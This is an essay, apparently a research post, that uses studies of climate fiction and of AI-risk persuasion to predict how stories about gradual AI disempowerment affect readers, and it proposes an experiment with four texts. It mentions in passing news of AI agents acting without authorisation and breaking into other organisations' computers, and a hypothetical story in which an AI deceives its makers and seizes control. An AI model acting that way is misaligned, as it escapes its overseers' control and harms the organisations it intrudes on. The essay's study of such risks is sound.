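Rob Nixon uses the term "slow violence" for harm that builds up too gradually to look like harm. Lahtinen and Löytty point out that people usually think of violence as quick and explosive. A hunt or a factory farm is easier to picture than the many consequences of a changing climate.

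A few of the 161 readers in Schneider-Mayerson's survey came away from a novel with the idea of slow harm. A man in Pennsylvania, probably the art teacher whose concerns *The Windup Girl* had reignited, said the novel had shown him that the future could be a nightmare without an apocalypse. He pictured "a slow loss of survival tools, basic needs, life, food and water". The court clerk, a very conservative man from Tennessee, didn't find *The Ice People* exciting, but it made him feel that "there is a lot more going on even though it doesn't seem like it".

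The clerk's answer is close to what an author writing about disempowerment would want to hear, but he gave his mistaken figure for ocean warming as the example, and that figure may not have come from the novel.

Both books are set far in the future, when the losses are already severe. They may show readers that slow decline can end badly without helping them recognise a decline happening around them. *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, in which a historian looks back on our time, seems to have done more to help readers connect the story to the present. A financial analyst in Missouri saw several parallels between the book and current events, and an educator still thought about its questions when he watched the news. The same form might suit stories about gradual disempowerment, because a historian can compress forty years of small changes into a few pages and point out when people could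 still have reversed them.

The only study in *Empirical Ecocriticism* that focuses on slow violence is about a documentary. Nicolai Skiveren interviewed Danish viewers about *Plastic China*, a 2016 film that shows what the international plastic recycling industry does to people and the environment in China. According to Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, the viewers had diverse emotional reactions and actively tried to interpret the film. Skiveren analysed their answers with Stuart Hall's encoding/decoding model, in which viewers may take a different meaning from a film than its makers put into it.

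According to a Gresham College lecture (2026), foreign audiences at screenings of *Plastic China* tended to favour individual action over criticism of the system that produces and exports the waste. This is a bad sign for stories about disempowerment, which is a systemic problem. People who responded by giving up their own chatbots would hardly affect how much a government depends on its citizens.

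This evidence is very thin. It consists of a few survey answers, a set of interviews and some audience reactions, with no control groups, and *Plastic China* isn't fiction. It makes it plausible that a story can make slow harm clear to some people, but it can't show how many or whether their beliefs changed.

### Can a text change what people think about AI?

A limited search found no experiment that tested a story about gradual disempowerment. The closest studies use other kinds of text, or stories about other subjects.

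One study suggests that a single reading can shift opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found negligible immediate effects. In a separate condition, people who read a text explicitly about the risks of AI did change their views within the session. A text's content may therefore matter more than whether AI is described as "thinking".

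*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much larger shift after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. No intervention in the 63-country climate megastudy raised belief by anywhere near as much, but the two studies measured different things. The Harvard audience had also chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

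Experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety trended slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had caused it.

The best evidence on stories comes from experiments on two other distant risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that people use to write a story about their own life under a future policy. They tested it with 1,007 people on science funding and 894 on satellite cybersecurity. Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's vignette on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect was 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations when compared with writing about something unrelated.

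Subtracting one pair of figures from the other suggests that the vignette alone made the risk feel closer by roughly 0.44 and 0.52. Even a dull-sounding danger like an attack on a satellite can therefore come to feel closer in one sitting. But a novel can't put each reader's own job and family into the plot, and helping to write the story may have made participants feel closer to it. Readers can also feel close to a risk without believing that it is likely or wanting the government to act.

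### Most readers will already be worried

The climate fiction readers in Schneider-Mayerson's survey were more worried about the climate than other respondents, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to choose climate fiction. Fiction about AI disempowerment should also attract readers who are already worried. People who dislike the subject can avoid it, and the Harvard audience put the risk at 50% before anyone had tried to persuade them.

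This prediction transfers fairly well because it depends more on how people choose books than on what the books are about. It could still fail if the novels don't look like warnings, for example if a publisher sells a story of gradual disempowerment as a family saga or a political satire. Readers who love technology might also pick up these novels because they are about AI.

A climate novel's most worried readers usually know its main message before they start, but a reader worried about AI may be new to the idea of gradual disempowerment. She may worry about her job, faked videos or killer robots without ever having considered that governments might stop needing her. In a survey on general concern about AI, she would count as already worried, but she could still learn something from the story.

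To check the prediction, researchers could survey people when they borrow or buy the novel, before they read it. If these people are no more worried about AI than people who borrow or buy similar novels on other subjects, the prediction is wrong.

### One story will have a small effect that fades

In the 2020 experiment on climate fiction, both the realist and the dystopian story had only small immediate effects, which were no longer detectable after a month.

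General worry about AI seems likely to follow the same pattern. People hear about AI constantly, so a few weeks after reading a short story, their worry will probably depend more on what they have heard since than on the story.

A change in the more specific belief, that governments respond to citizens because they need their taxes, might last, since hardly anyone has a settled opinion on it. Students' views on farm subsidies seemed to stay changed after they read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*. Annie's story, the animation about a climate march, also had a medium-sized effect on a specific belief about government. A disempowerment story could therefore have a larger and longer-lasting effect on its central idea than a climate story has on worry.

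I predict that less than half of the initial effect on worry will remain after a month. Predicting that the effect will be undetectable by then would be less useful, because that would probably come true in any small study. If a large experiment found an effect of 0.20 on the first day and 0.18 a month later, with a margin of error of 0.07 on each, that would count strongly against the prediction. An immediate effect on worry well above 0.5, or one precisely estimated to be close to zero, would count against the first part of the prediction.

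### A good article may raise policy support just as much

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personal stories made policy risks feel closer than a vignette did. This advantage was almost the same size as the one AI-written climate letters had over a factual report in raising parents' empathy, but those letters didn't raise support for climate policies any more than the report did. If stories about AI follow the same pattern, a disempowerment story will make the future feel closer than an article does, but it won't raise support for a law any more than the article does.

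The reading experiment on AI risks also suggests that a text doesn't need characters or a plot to change people's views. But the experiment didn't test a story, so it can't rule out that one would have changed them more.

Journalists writing about the climate can report measured temperatures and past floods, but a journalist writing about a country that no longer needs its citizens has to reason about something nobody has seen, with oil states as an imperfect precedent. If readers find a long chain of argument hard to follow, a story that goes through the same steps with characters might do better than an article. The prediction is therefore less secure than it is for climate change.

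Policy support is also harder to define. Climate researchers can ask about a carbon tax, which most experts would recognise as a climate policy. Asking about paying everyone an income from taxes on AI could give misleading results, because Kulveit and colleagues think this might leave people more dependent on the state. A reader who took in their argument might support the payments less than before.

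The prediction would fail if a large experiment compared several stories with several equally well-written articles, and the stories raised support for an agreed list of policies clearly more than the articles did. With only one of each, the result might reflect an excellent story and a weak article.

### A bleak story may lead to resignation or private preparation

A few readers responded to bleak climate fiction by giving up, like the technician who read *Ultimatum*, or by looking after themselves, like the chemist who read *The Healer*. Empirical Ecocriticism describes graduate research by McPhaul-Guerrier in which viewers of climate films felt unable to make a difference in the face of larger social structures, and calls their experience inherently ambiguous.

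The extended parallel process model predicts such responses when readers are frightened but don't strongly believe they can reduce the threat, and with disempowerment they have little reason to believe it. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control over institutions, but these are projects for researchers and governments. A climate novelist can at least show a character campaigning for a known policy.

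Private preparation, by contrast, would be easy. A reader could retrain for a job that AI can't yet do, or buy shares in AI companies to profit from the change. Buying the shares might be sensible for her family, but it would also help fund the process the author was warning about.

The main evidence against this prediction is the experiment with *The Ministry for the Future*. Among Americans who already cared about the climate, a dystopian text produced stronger intentions to act than one that mixed dystopia with hope. Similarly, a teacher in Louisiana said that *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, one of the bleakest books in the 2016 survey, had strengthened his resolve to save energy and to vote for politicians who take the climate crisis seriously.

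These readers may have already known what they could do. If so, fiction about AI disempowerment would be more likely to leave readers resigned, because few have a remedy in mind. But prior knowledge is only one explanation of the result, so the prediction has moderate support at best.

An experimenter could test this prediction by giving some people a bleak story and others the same story with a course of action added, such as a town voting to keep human judges and succeeding. The prediction would be wrong if readers of the bleak version were at least as willing as the other readers to act collectively, and no more inclined to give up or prepare privately.

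How the author portrays the powerless characters may also matter. In an experiment on environmental news by Jessica Gall Myrick and Mary Beth Oliver, readers felt more compassion and less pity when the victims of an injustice spoke more for themselves. Compassion was associated with more support for regulating water quality, but pity was not. A novel whose characters are comfortable but helpless might inspire mostly pity, though the news stories were about other people's misfortunes and the novel would be about the reader's own future.

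### Some readers will fear the wrong danger

*The Water Knife* made some readers afraid of climate migrants, although Bacigalupi was warning about drought. Other readers in the 2016 survey saw the danger too narrowly. A student in Arizona concluded from the same novel that Phoenix needs to ration its water and stop expanding, which is reasonable but leaves out the cause of the drought.

A conservative man in New York said that *The Carbon Diaries: 2015*, the novel about carbon rationing, had frightened him because it was realistic. It seemed realistic to him because he could imagine governments "regulating things like this", so he may have been afraid of climate change, of rationing or of both.

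Readers of a disempowerment story could make similar mistakes. Most likely, they would take it for the familiar story and conclude that the machines will revolt. Others might blame one greedy executive, a foreign country or people who have fallen in love with chatbots. Including any of these to make the plot more exciting makes the mistake more likely. Kulveit and colleagues stress that disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but it is hard to write a plot without a culprit.

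This is the weakest of the five inferences. It is based on a handful of readers' own accounts, and the wrong lessons came from features specific to the books they read. A less violent novel might not have made anyone afraid of migrants. The experiment on human-like descriptions of AI counts slightly against the inference, because those descriptions hardly changed how people saw AI, but a phrase in a short text is much less vivid than a character in a novel.

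The prediction is also almost impossible to refute as it stands, because any book will have some readers who misunderstand it. A testable version is that a disempowerment story will raise fear of a hostile takeover by at least half as much as it raises belief in gradual disempowerment. That version would be false if the story clearly raised belief in gradual disempowerment but hardly changed fear of a takeover.

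### How far AI differs from climate change

Opinion on AI is probably less settled and less partisan than American opinion on climate change, and people have had much less time to form a view on gradual disempowerment. That should make readers easier to persuade, and the large shift at Harvard fits this. But the next story they read may change their minds back just as easily. Opinions could also harden quickly if a political party adopts the issue, and earlier results would then no longer apply.

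Decades of films have made hostile robots easy to imagine. By the simulation heuristic, this should make people more willing to believe that AI could be dangerous, which helps an author writing about AI risk. It may also make gradual disempowerment seem less likely by comparison, since most readers have never seen it on screen. The news in 2026 probably has both effects too. Reports of AI agents acting without authorisation, including breaking into other organisations' computers, make loss of control more believable, but they resemble the start of a film about hostile robots. Readers who have followed them may expect danger from systems that disobey and overlook the danger from systems that work as intended.

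People also enjoy the benefits of AI every day. A reader who likes her AI tutor or companion has a reason to discount a story that portrays it as part of a problem, as many conservatives discounted climate novels. Climate fiction writers face a similar problem, because they ask readers to worry about cars, flights and cheap meat. If construal level theory is right, daily use of AI may help the author, because a story can begin with something the reader did that morning, such as letting an AI system choose her news.

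Gradual AI disempowerment has no agreed remedy. This might spare the story some opposition, because people haven't yet come to dislike a particular solution, as some people dislike carbon taxes. But it also leaves readers with nothing in particular to support, and makes it harder for researchers to measure real behaviour.

On balance, these differences suggest that a good story could change beliefs about disempowerment more than the climate results predict, but lead to even less action. The prediction about beliefs depends on readers understanding which danger the author means, and no climate experiment has measured that understanding.

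### A test with four texts

A randomised experiment could check most of these predictions at once. The researchers would assign each participant one of four texts of about the same length:

- The disempowerment story follows a family in a town where the main employer, the local paper and the council each come to need people less. Every AI system in it works as intended.
- The takeover story has the same family and the same town, but an AI system deceives its makers and seizes control.
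- The factual text explains the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, including the objections to it, without characters or a plot.
- The control story follows the same family through a year in which AI plays no part.

Using the same family in all three stories would keep one from doing better than the others just because its heroine is more likeable. One version of each text wouldn't be enough, so the researchers should commission several authors to each write all four.

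Participants would then say how far they agree with statements about separate beliefs, such as these:

| Belief | Example statement |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need their work and taxes. |
| Gradual loss | People could lose most of their influence even if AI systems always followed instructions. |
| Value of influence | Losing that influence would be a serious harm even if everyone became richer. |
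| Takeover | An AI system could seize power against the wishes of the people who built it. |
| Own prospects | AI could make it hard for me to earn a living. |
| Efficacy | By acting together, people can keep their influence over how governments and companies use AI. |

Suppose the control group averages 4.0 out of 7 for both gradual loss and takeover, while readers of the disempowerment story average 4.2 for gradual loss and 4.5 for takeover. The story has then raised fear of takeover more than fear of gradual loss. Researchers who asked only how worried people were about AI would probably miss this and call the story a success.

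The researchers should ask an open question before showing these statements, which could give the answer away. They could ask, "How might people lose influence over society in the next thirty years?" Schneider-Mayerson's request to picture the people most affected by climate change worked similarly. Assistants who don't know which text each person read could then count how many answers describe institutions needing people less and how many describe machines rebelling.

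The researchers could look for resignation and private preparation by offering participants a small bonus to keep, donate to an organization working on human control of AI, or spend on a course in job skills. Many people in every group will keep the money, so keeping it wouldn't prove resignation, but a higher share among readers of the disempowerment story than in the control group would be a warning sign.

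Everyone would answer the same questions a month later. The researchers would need about 6,280 people across the four groups to return to have a good chance of detecting a remaining effect of 0.1 with a simple comparison. They should also record major AI news during that month. A dramatic incident would affect all four groups, but it could push the control group's takeover score so high that the stories no longer seemed to make a difference.

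The experiment would not test the prediction that a disempowerment story will mostly reach readers who already accept its main idea, because survey participants don't choose what they read. The researchers could partly test this by describing the four texts beforehand and asking participants which one they would rather read. If the people who choose the disempowerment story already score highest on gradual loss, that would support the prediction.
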